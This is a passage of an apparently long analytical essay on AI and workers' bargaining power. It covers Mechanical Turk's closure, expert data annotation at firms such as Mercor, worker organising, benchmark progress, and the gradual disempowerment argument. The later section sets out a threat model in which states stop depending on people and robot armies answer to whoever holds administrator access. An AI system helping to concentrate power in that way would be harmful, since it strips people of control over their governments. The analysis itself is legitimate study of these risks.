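Crowd workers had also started using ChatGPT. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They used keystroke data and a program trained to recognise ChatGPT's writing to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The Next Web reported this as up to 46% of the platform's workers, but the study can't support that claim, because the sample was small and chatbots are unusually convenient for summarising. The result was still bad for the platform, because requesters who are satisfied with ChatGPT's answers can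 get them more cheaply by using it directly.

### Why Mechanical Turk closed

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on 30 July 2026 and shut it down on 30 September. In its notice, Amazon said only that the decision followed "an assessment". TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) links the closure to AI taking over simple data tasks, which probably played some part.

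There are other plausible causes. Krista Pawloski, a worker who organises with the advocacy group Turkopticon, told CNBC that Mechanical Turk had been in decline for years because Amazon invested less in it while competitors drew workers away. These competitors also sold human annotation, so a lack of demand for human labels can't fully explain the decline. Amazon had tried to follow them. In 2018 it repositioned Mechanical Turk as a tool for annotating AI training data, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*.

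Workers had about five weeks' notice of the closure. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) explain how workers can collect what requesters still owe them, but offer nothing for the future income they will lose.

For some people that was a serious loss. Pawloski began working on the platform in 2008 while on maternity leave. After losing a job in 2012, she did it full time to care for her son, who has special needs. She describes it as meaningful income with flexible hours, and she could do it on a phone. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, needed to work from home after a serious illness in 2015, when remote jobs were rarer. She objects to the idea that workers like her chose low pay, because she had "no meaningful choice". The flexibility was most valuable to people who couldn't take an ordinary job, and those people had the least to fall back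 on when a requester paid badly.

### From labels to grading criteria

Annotation has moved towards people with more training. Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 of them for *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, and explains why AI companies wanted them. Early versions of ChatGPT learned to sound fluent from examples and ratings from thousands of people. By about 2025, this approach produced models that sounded clever but were too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was the exception, because software can check whether code runs, so a model can try repeatedly and learn from the results.

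No program can check a marketing plan in the same way, so AI companies pay professionals to write the equivalent of a test. An annotator might write a realistic client request, an ideal answer, and a rubric, which is a detailed checklist for judging other answers. Another AI model can then use the rubric to score thousands of attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some annotators also write out the reasoning that leads to the ideal answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.

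Companies often want only requests that their model can't yet handle, which annotators call stumpers. Other companies pay for imaginary workplaces. In one kind of project, a team of consultants or bankers gets email accounts and calendars and produces a hundred or more documents for a fictional company, such as a mining firm that might move into data centres. A second team then looks for tasks in this workplace that the model fails and writes rubrics for them.

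People outside law and finance can also get this work. Dzieza found advertisements seeking chefs, police sergeants, private investigators and experts in the humour of North American teenagers. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes AI companies hiring reporters for what is basically editorial work, judging whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured.

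### Mercor's pay and its cancelled projects

Mercor, one of the largest firms in this business, began in 2023 as a recruitment platform for engineers. Its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, according to its chief executive (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). The valuation doubled even though Meta had stopped being a customer after a data breach, a loss reported in July (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

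Some of the pay is very good. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Contractors in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) call the pay excellent. According to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), Sara Kubik, a lawyer with her own practice, uses the work to fill slow months and finds it rewarding. She doubts that AI will replace lawyers but is less sure about some legal assistants.

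Those rates are a poor guide to what a typical contractor earns. Mercor was paying out more than $1.5 million a day in late 2025, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, and Mercor says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week. If both figures describe roughly the same period, the average is about $350 per person per week. Many presumably wanted only a few hours' work, but others were waiting for more.

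In the best-documented pay cut, in November 2025, Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged the contents of Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. Mercor had told them the project would last until the end of the year, but ended it because of "scope changes". It soon invited them to a new project, Nova. One worker told Dzieza that Nova was exactly the same job at $16 an hour, or 24% less. That was below the minimum wage in California and some other states, but thousands of people joined anyway. Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, which draws on Business Insider's reporting, describes Nova as similar to the earlier project.

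Experts reported the same pattern as the people who tagged videos, a job that takes no advanced degree. A worker whom Dzieza calls Katya was enjoying her first Mercor project, writing rubrics, when Mercor paused it after two days and then cancelled it. A later project added harder requirements, allowed no extra time, and paid $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose and pay fell as projects went on. Some people stopped the company's monitoring software and worked unpaid to avoid seeming slow. Unhappy workers are probably more willing to talk to a journalist, so these accounts may make the work sound worse than it usually is. Mercor's spokesperson said that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

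The interruptions come partly from how AI companies develop models. A company might find that its model is weak at chemistry and order a batch of data from a firm like Mercor, which recruits chemists. Work stops while the AI company tests whether the data helped. If it did, the company may want organic chemistry next, or biology, or the same data from a cheaper supplier. The annotation firm often gets little warning, so it avoids promising its workers anything.

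Four platforms hired and fired the screenwriter Ruth Fowler on a total of seven projects from February to April 2026, according to an extract in Longreads (2026). Surge AI's workers often learn that they have lost their jobs only when they log in and find no tasks. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had laid off about 500 annotators, around a third of the team and mostly generalists, while planning to hire many more specialists. The same month, Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates answers for Google's AI, had laid off more than 200 people during a dispute over pay and conditions. Documents seen by Wired suggested that the raters had been helping to train a system to automate the rating.

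### Does AI make this work more valuable?

Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable, or in other words that AI complements expert annotation. Foody's company profits if customers believe this, but the prices support it. No language model in 2005 could have learned much from a lawyer's written criticism, but in 2026 an hour of it could be worth $400 or more to an AI company.

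The same improvement can make a person's knowledge worthless to the buyer. Dzieza interviewed a worker with a master's degree in linguistics who had written rubrics steadily for a year. Late in 2025, the models became much harder to stump. Whatever obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, the model found the right papers. He and the others on the project went from finishing three or four rubrics a week to one if they were lucky, and then the project ended. By then the platforms were looking for doctors, teachers and human-resources managers. He had been out of work for five months when the article appeared.

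So AI can complement the annotation industry while substituting for one annotator after another. The industry may have plenty of work left, since Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States alone, all with tasks on which nobody has yet tested a model. But when demand moves to medicine, a linguist can't become a doctor, and Mercor can recruit a doctor instead.

Future models may also need less help to learn a new field. Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds imitations of business software where AI agents can practise. People still have to decide what counts as success in these environments, but an agent can practise in the same one any number of times.

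### Replacing a worker who refuses

Annotators clearly meet the first of the four conditions for leverage, since AI companies need the work. Crowd workers met none of the others. A requester could replace someone who refused a task with the next person to open the page, and later with a language model. The workers lived all over the world, and most never met one another. Someone who depends on $2 an hour can't save enough to stop working for long.

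Experts with rare skills must be harder to replace, but the companies keep far more people available than they use. Foody says that Mercor's network has more than five million experts. If 30,000 work in a given week, the network has over 160 people for each one working. If Mercor's weekly figure has since grown tenfold, it still has more than 16. Most of them won't have the right expertise for a particular project, but a company needs only a few who do.

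Keeping this reserve of workers costs the companies almost nothing. AI conducts many of the interviews, and because the workers are officially independent contractors, the companies don't owe them holidays, overtime or pay for time spent waiting. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three.

High pay doesn't show that a worker is hard to replace, either. In the Nash formula, pay also depends on the worker's outside option. Suppose a lawyer's grading is worth $600 an hour to an AI company and the lawyer could earn $380 from clients. If another equally good lawyer will do the grading for $400, the first can't get more than $400. Of that $400, $380 reflects what the lawyer could earn elsewhere, and only $20 comes from the AI company's need for the work. If AI later reduced what clients pay lawyers, the rate for training AI would probably fall too.

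Competition between annotation firms can help workers for a while. When Mercor was recruiting aggressively in 2025, workers reported better pay than elsewhere and human supervisors who answered questions. People who have managed such firms told Dzieza that new ones often start this way and get worse as they compete for contracts. They have only about half a dozen big AI companies to sell to, and each can take its business elsewhere, as Meta did. Mercor now also sells to large companies outside the AI industry. If enough of these companies want their own experts, workers may get a better deal, because a firm that treats workers badly could lose them to a competitor.

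### Acting together and holding out

Expert annotators find it harder to organise because they can't freely discuss their work. Their contracts forbid them to name the customer, sometimes even to colleagues, and allow only a very vague description of the work. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this secrecy keeps workers' pay down. They can't prove their experience to another employer, so they can't charge more for it.

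Companies also control where workers talk. When Mercor moved people to the Nova project, it removed most chat channels and private messaging between workers. Workers complained on Mercor's official Reddit forum, and the company's moderators deleted the posts. The workers then set up two forums of their own. They also briefly had an accidental mailing list when a request for help went to more than a thousand people on the project and many replied to everyone.

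Some experts can hold out for better pay more easily than most crowd workers could. Kubik has clients, and some Mercor contractors have kept their regular jobs, so they can turn down a project that pays too little. This protects them but may do little for other workers. A lawyer who does the work as a sideline has less reason to join a strike than someone who depends on the income, and can take a striker's job without giving up much.

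Many others turned to annotation because their work had disappeared. A graphic designer in her fifties had lost 85% of her business, which she blamed on AI. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, found Mercor through a Writers Guild Facebook group. The guild's contract restricts how studios use AI, but it doesn't cover members who train AI for other companies. For five weeks Mercor told Mimi a project was about to start. Katya decided $16 an hour wasn't worth it and applied for a job in a coffee shop, where she would at least know her hours.

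The AI companies seem well able to wait out a strike. They regularly leave projects idle for weeks while they test data or change their minds, so a strike of a few weeks would not put much pressure on them unless it came at a bad time. They could also keep using the rubrics that the striking experts had already written.

### What organising has won

Turkopticon is the longest-running project to help crowd workers. The researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman created it as a browser extension that let Mechanical Turk workers rate requesters, because the platform only let requesters rate workers. Workers could use it to avoid requesters who paid badly or rejected good work. In 2014, workers on a related site, Dynamo, wrote guidelines for academics on fair pay. A few institutions adopted similar guidelines, but Kauffman says the work was still typically underpaid. Neither project gave workers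 a contract with Amazon, and workers had no say in the decision to close the platform.

The Communications Workers of America (CWA), an established union, won a larger gain. Its Alphabet Workers Union organised people who rate Google's search results for the contractor RaterLabs. In January 2023, after a public campaign, their pay rose from as little as $10 an hour to between $14 and $14.50. But in early 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, the company that owned RaterLabs, which the union said would affect at least 2,000 people. Google described the decision as part of a wider review of suppliers, and it may have been, but a raise from a contractor is worth little if the contractor's customer can leave.

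*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America's Alphabet branch and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers. The median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and a quarter of the workers relied on public assistance. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Three unpaid hours a week would reduce the median worker's effective pay to about $13.60 an hour, and eight would reduce it to about $11.75. The sample is small and the union is campaigning on the issue, so the figures may not be typical. The report also discusses workers who value flexible and accessible work, which they could keep with better pay and paid waiting time.

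In Kenya, where data labellers often earn only a few dollars a day, the Data Labelers Association is asking for better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh secrecy agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography and then work a second job posing as a chatbot's various personas. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes one of the association's largest events, held in Nairobi to sign up members and help them tell their stories. The association is still building the capacity to act together and has nothing comparable yet to the American dockworkers' contract. Companies may also go elsewhere. Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI, abruptly stopped offering work in Kenya in 2024.

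By March 2026 workers had filed three class actions against Mercor within six months, arguing that it controls them closely enough to make them employees. Surge AI and Scale AI have faced similar suits, and Scale was settling. Winning would entitle the workers to a minimum wage and overtime. But Glenn Danas, whose firm is suing Mercor, points out that annotators are in some ways easier to replace than Uber drivers. Drivers have to be in the city where they work, so they can organise and press for local rules there, while an annotation company can recruit wherever people will accept lower pay.

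The economist Daron Acemoglu suggests to Dzieza that workers may need union-like organisations that own data collectively and stop companies from playing sellers off against one another. This could deal with the leftover rubrics. If an association of chemists licensed its members' work for a year at a time, a company that fell out with them would lose the old data as well as the new. But the licence would have to forbid companies to keep using models trained on the data, which a court might find hard to enforce. Chemists outside the association could also sell their own data for less.

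In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* (In These Times), Pawloski argues that human labour made AI possible and can also be used to halt it. A strike by annotators at every firm would hurt the big AI companies, because they are racing one another, and one that couldn't get medical data would soon worry about a competitor that could. But existing models would keep running, and the companies could still improve them in fields where software can check the answers. The most important of these fields is programming, which the companies also need to develop the next model.

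## How quickly human-only tasks have closed

Annotators can hurt AI companies by refusing to work, but only while the companies still need them. The tasks described so far give some idea of how long that need lasts. In this table, a machine has "matched" people once it handles typical cases about as well as they do.

| Task | People started | A machine matched them | People stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
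| Helping chess engines choose moves | Late 1990s | Probably mid-2010s | Mid-2010s, later in correspondence chess |
| Recording wild birds and plants | Early 2000s | Not yet | Still doing it |
| Labelling photographs as a game | 2003 | After the game had closed | 2011 |
| Sorting short texts on Mechanical Turk | 2005 | 2023 | 2026, when Amazon closed the site |
| Reading scanned words for reCAPTCHA | 2007 | 2012–14 | From 2014 |
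| Sorting galaxies by shape | 2007 | 2014, for the easy ones | Still doing a small share |
| Predicting protein shapes in Foldit | Late 2000s | About 2020 | Most had moved to design by 2020 |
| Picking out traffic lights for reCAPTCHA | 2014 | 2016–20 | Google began replacing the test in 2026 |
| Steering simulated atoms in Quantum Moves | By 2015 | Before people started | Unclear |
| Writing linguistics rubrics | About 2024 | Late 2025 | Soon afterwards |

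Where machines caught up, they mostly took between five and twenty years. The one-year figure for linguistics rubrics rests on a single worker's account.

Tasks that started later seem to have closed faster, but part of this apparent acceleration is an artefact of counting only tasks that have already closed. A closed task that started in 2014 can have lasted at most 12 years, while one that started in 1997 could have lasted 29. Any task from 2014 that will last 30 years is still open, so it has no closing date yet.

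The dates in the third column are also close together. Reading scanned words, classifying galaxies and identifying traffic lights all stopped being human-only tasks between 2012 and 2020, after neural networks became good at recognising pictures. Language models then learned to sort texts on almost any topic at about the same time. Someone who loses one of these tasks to AI may therefore find that AI can do similar tasks too.

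People can keep doing a task long after they have lost any power to bargain over it, and how long they continue depends a good deal on whether anyone has to pay them. Website visitors kept clicking on traffic lights for years after programs could do it, because their time cost Google nothing. Free labour is also one reason volunteers still sort galaxies. On Mechanical Turk, requesters had to pay workers, and ChatGPT could label texts for about a thirtieth of the price. The site closed three years later, though it had already been declining for other reasons.

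### Freelance projects and unfamiliar games

Few of the tasks in the table were anyone's whole job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on work closer to a whole job. It uses 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers, had already completed in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional did, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

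In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The model's immediate predecessor had passed 17.9%.

Freelancers might not have noticed the early part of this rise. Suppose a project costs $600, and a client can have an AI attempt it and a person check the result for $80 in total. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer after all. At a pass rate of 2.5%, trying AI first costs $665 on average, so the client hires the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it costs about $432, and the freelancer loses about two projects in five. Trying AI first starts to save money at a pass rate of about 13%. Below that, AI's improvement doesn't reduce the freelancer's income, unless clients can tell in advance which projects AI will do well.

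It is also easier for a model to pass a test on a self-contained project than to be a good colleague. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

People lost their lead even faster on a test of learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out the rules and the aim by trying moves. People could solve all of the games, most within a few minutes. A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people, and in March 2026 the best models scored below 1%.

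By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% on an adapted setup that also preserved its reasoning between moves (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one (Mowshowitz 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard setup, at 79% (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

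People normally remember their own reasoning, so the adapted setup may be the fairer comparison. Machines caught up on that setup in about six months. But GPT-6 Astra's run on the standard setup cost $26,000, probably far more than paying people to play the same games for a few minutes each.

### Choosing what to research

People are still better than AI at choosing between research proposals, though their lead is less certain than it looks. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers scored AI safety research proposals written by an AI model. They scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

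Other researchers would pick the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and most of the others were hard to distinguish from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. So being good at long tasks did not make a model good at choosing between proposals.

But before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and the models had no such discussion. In the forum thread about *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked the proposals over. With so few proposals, each model's score could also be off by about ten points either way. Because the correct answer is whatever the researchers preferred, a model with better judgement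 would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

Machines have done much better at designing experiments, a related skill whose results people can check. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts the same eight problems in AI research and compared the experiments they designed. A separate AI system wrote all the code, so programming skill made no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best expert attempts. It needed less than half the computing time to reach a given score, and a run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

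The model's estimated speed advantage is 2.3-fold, but anything from 1.15 to 4.4 would fit the data. The speed advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback, which probably helped the models.

Political science shows a similar split. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), graders compared proposals from 19 models with condensed papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics, without knowing which was which. They judged that nearly all the models released in 2026 designed better studies than Snyder had, but they thought much less of the models' questions. The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were good, so it is hard to say what the models would have to learn.

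*IdeaTaste* (2026) finds a different weakness. It compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the later work of human researchers in four areas of computer science. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions that people pursued but worse at turning them into concrete approaches. The two studies' results are hard to reconcile. One possible explanation is that a natural experiment in politics follows a set method that a model can learn from Snyder's papers, while developing a new approach to machine learning often doesn't.

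Disagreement about quality protects this work from automation, because developers cannot easily train a model towards a target that experts dispute. It does much less to protect researchers' bargaining power. If two experienced researchers judging independently agree only 53% of the time, an employer who replaces one of them with a model may never notice what it has lost. A researcher whose hunches have repeatedly proved right is in a better position, but building such a record can take years.

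### Are these tasks typical?

Most of the tasks that closed were quick to score, and the people doing them produced examples for machines to learn from. Ordinary work often lacks these features. *ARC-AGI-3* gives two conditions for automating a field with current reasoning models. The model must already know enough about the field, and there must be an exact measure of whether its answers are right.

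Its designers also suspect that some models had trained on enormous numbers of puzzles like those in the first two ARC tests. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and learn from the correct ones, but nobody can do the same with difficult conversations between a teacher and a parent.

Closing times also depend on which tasks are chosen. Human computation is biased towards problems that suit machines, which should make its closing times short. The ARC tests should last longer because, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), their designers look for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI".

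Yet each version of ARC-AGI has lasted for less time than the one before. The first lasted from 2019 to 2024. On the second, the best score was 3% in May 2025 (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025), and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% by November 2026. The third lasted six to eight months on the adapted setup, depending on whether 99.9% counts as a pass. Prizes and publicity shorten these times by giving developers a reason to work on the tests, but a large payroll also gives developers a reason to automate the work it pays for.

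Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that involve dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. All of these are probably harder for AI than the projects they kept. But they also left out back-end programming, because their evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser. Programming is among the things AI does best, and the index contains less software and writing than most earlier tests. So we cannot assume that 41.3% is too high for remote work as a whole, although it would certainly be too high for all work.

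People may also find new things to do. Autor and Thompson note that by 2018 about 60% of American workers were employed in specialities that did not exist in 1940. A list of tasks made in 1940 could not have included that work, and a list of the tasks AI has taken over since 1997 similarly leaves out any new work people may find.

The share of people in old specialities fell from 100% to 40% over 78 years, shrinking by about 1.2% a year. That is close to the 1% a year at which machines take over the remaining tasks in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, where wages keep rising. The Remote Labor Index, however, moved by almost 39 percentage points in 13 months. If AI takes over existing work at anything like that speed, new specialities will have to appear much faster than they did in the twentieth century.

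New specialities will also have to be ones that AI cannot quickly learn. Writing rubrics for AI systems is new work, but it gave one linguist only about a year of steady employment.

The best reason to expect the same pattern in other work is that AI has already moved well beyond small, simple tasks. The Mechanical Turk workers who lost their lead were labelling tweets for a few cents, while Jaffe and Sherburn's experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

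Developers also pay professionals to write rubrics so that more work can be scored. But Mazeika and colleagues found that a design could satisfy every item on a checklist and still fall short of professional standards, so they asked people to judge each project as a whole. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) accepts that AI can take over research tasks where the goal is to improve a metric, but thinks people will still have to decide which metrics are worth improving.

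AI models are also starting to make progress on physical tasks, at least in simulation. On RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor. Simulated robots need no installation or repairs, so these scores are weak evidence of when real robots will replace workers such as plumbers.

The closing times are therefore a reasonable guide to desk work that someone can check within a few days, but a poor one to work that depends on trust, physical presence or results that take years to appear. Much of today's employment may involve at least one of these.

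### Employment so far

Studies published in 2026 give a mixed picture of whether the rapid closing of human-only tasks has put many people out of work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement in the United States, apart from the gap among young workers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no fall in the total number of people employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

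These studies cannot show much about the effect of the newest models, because their data presumably come from before November 2026, when the best published score on the Remote Labor Index roughly doubled. Firms also take time to change how they work. Mechanical Turk stayed open for three years after ChatGPT overtook its workers, and replacing an insurance company's staff is harder than switching to a new source of data labels.

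The American and French results do suggest that when employers cut back, they may begin by hiring fewer young people. That makes resistance less likely, because people whom a firm never hired cannot walk out, and its existing staff still have their jobs and may see no reason to strike for strangers.

### Time to organise

In task after task, people lost their absolute advantage. However quickly this happened, it is consistent with the claim that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. But an employer who needed people for one of these tasks no longer does, which weakens workers' bargaining power even if they soon find other jobs.

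To use their leverage, workers have to organise before AI can do their task, and even many years may not be enough. Mechanical Turk's workers had 18 years before a language model could match them at sorting texts, and they never got a contract with Amazon.

Workers who have too little time to organize are very unlikely to succeed. A group of strangers has to find one another, agree on demands, survive the employer's first response and negotiate. Most new unions would probably still be recruiting after 13 months. In that time, the best AI agents went from failing almost every freelance project in the Remote Labor Index to passing two in five.

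Workers who already have a union are much better placed, because they need leverage only when they sign a contract. If a machine can do one of the dockworkers' protected jobs by 2027, the employer still can't use it until their contract expires in 2030. A long contract can therefore turn a short period of leverage into several years of protection. At the next negotiation, though, the employer will already have a replacement, so the union will have much less leverage.

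## The gradual disempowerment argument, premise by premise

A union contract can protect dockworkers after a machine has learned their jobs, but only because courts will enforce it. Shares, pensions and votes also keep their value only while a state goes on honouring them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that states will always do so, and they build their argument from six claims. In plain words, these are:

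1. Economies, cultures and states mostly serve people at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. They serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If they come to rely less on people, both kinds of control will weaken.
4. They already reward some things that harm people, and AI will chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
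5. They influence one another, so trouble in one can spread to the rest.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

Companies and governments replace people with AI because it does the work better, and those that refuse fall behind. This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone or plotting to take over.

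People exercise explicit control when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike, and implicit control without trying. Supermarkets stock food because their customers have wages to spend, and an official who thinks an order is immoral can be slow to carry it out. A strike combines both, since refusing to work is deliberate but succeeds only if someone depends on the work. Votes are harder to classify because nobody has to work in order to vote. If elections remain effective after labour has lost its value, people can use them to protect everything else.

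Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay rich, and may get richer, while their share of influence shrinks. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. In the absolute kind, people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy, because AI has outbid them for land and energy or because maintaining the supply chains they rely on is no longer profitable.

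*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. A city that lets AI run its buses has only delegated a job, as long as the council can still cancel the arrangement.

### If everyone keeps a job

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, restated the case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He accepted the argument from comparative advantage in principle but doubted that employers would hire people in practice, because people are a lot of trouble to employ.

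The political argument doesn't depend on whether he is right about that, because a state can stop depending on workers even while they all still have jobs. In the earlier invented example, pay doubled while the labour share fell from 60% to 1.2%. If the government taxed all income at the same rate, workers would pay twice as much tax as before, but a tax strike by them would cost the government only 1.2% of its revenue, down from 60%.

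Taxing wages more heavily would not restore the dependence. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of national income:

*s*/(1 + *es*),

where *s* is the labour share and *e* measures how strongly the taxable amount of labour responds to tax. If *e* is 1, the maximum is 37.5% of national income when workers earn 60% of it, and about 1.2% when they earn 1.2%.

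So claim 1 of the reassuring argument, that people always have a comparative advantage in something, is compatible with all six claims of the disempowerment argument.

### Did states serve people because they needed them?

Kulveit and colleagues rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly for the history. Rulers needed money and soldiers to fight wars, so they had to bargain with the people who could supply them. Later, states needed educated workers to compete economically and motivated soldiers for mass armies, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education, and about two generations later both countries were democracies.

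Soldiers also limit what a government can do, because they come from the population and can refuse orders. Duvenaud gives the example of a coup in which somebody announces on the radio that they are the new president. People can call the soldiers they know and ask whether it is true. If the army consists of robots, people have no soldiers to call, and whoever has administrator access commands the army.

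But rulers who need people have often coerced them. North Korea needs its people to farm, dig coal and fill a very large army, yet gives them almost no say in government. Duvenaud uses North Korea to show how little control people can have over a government, and his version of the premise is narrower. He says that Western states have treated people well for the past two or three hundred years because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best recipe for growth.

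That is more plausible, since it is easier to force someone to dig than to invent. It also implies that if AI took over research and management before manual work such as digging, a state could lose its reason to keep people free while it still needed their labour.

### The comparison with oil states

Oil is the closest thing to a test of the premise, because it gives a government money that it doesn't have to get from its citizens. Political scientists call countries that live mainly on such income *rentier states*. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI will give governments and companies the same incentives. In their view, the powerful invest in ordinary people either because it brings in taxes or profits or because those people could otherwise remove them from power. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would get no return from spending on schools.

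The comparison fits autocracies well. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) describes a pooled analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil reliably makes democracy less likely. Since 1960, no autocracy with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico has successfully become democratic. Bad government is unlikely to cause the oil wealth, because companies explore less in badly governed countries. The effect seems to have begun after the 1970s, when many governments took over oil revenue that had gone to foreign companies.

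Some of the studies Ross reviews find that oil makes existing democracies more stable, and others find no such effect. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that the United States and Canada industrialised with the help of resource revenue and stayed democratic throughout. Oil also arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

Norway is the best-known exception. Drago and Laine reply that when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had honest officials, working courts and an active press. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

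This explains Norway, and it is also encouraging, because the United States and much of Europe will already have democratic institutions when advanced AI arrives. If such institutions can protect people from the effects of oil money, they might do the same with AI money. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions are one solution, but they doubt that many countries can achieve them, since few are as well run as Norway and global freedom had declined for 19 years in a row by 2024.

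They also suggest treating it as a warning sign when a state's revenue starts to look more like an oil state's than like that of the average rich democracy, where corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in 2022. Their own figures show that this is too simple, because citizens can fare very differently in states that depend on resources to a similar degree. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, and mining about a third of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's. Norway has a savings fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, while nearly three quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day.

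Norway still depends on its people, so it isn't evidence of how a country would treat people it hardly needed. Its government gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil and gas, and Norwegians staff the army, the ministries and the oil platforms. No country has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people, so no other country provides that evidence either.

### Leverage from the threat of revolt

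Some autocracies with oil have looked after their people, and the reason matters for bargaining power. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. (Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to include Oman among oil states where most people live in abject poverty.)

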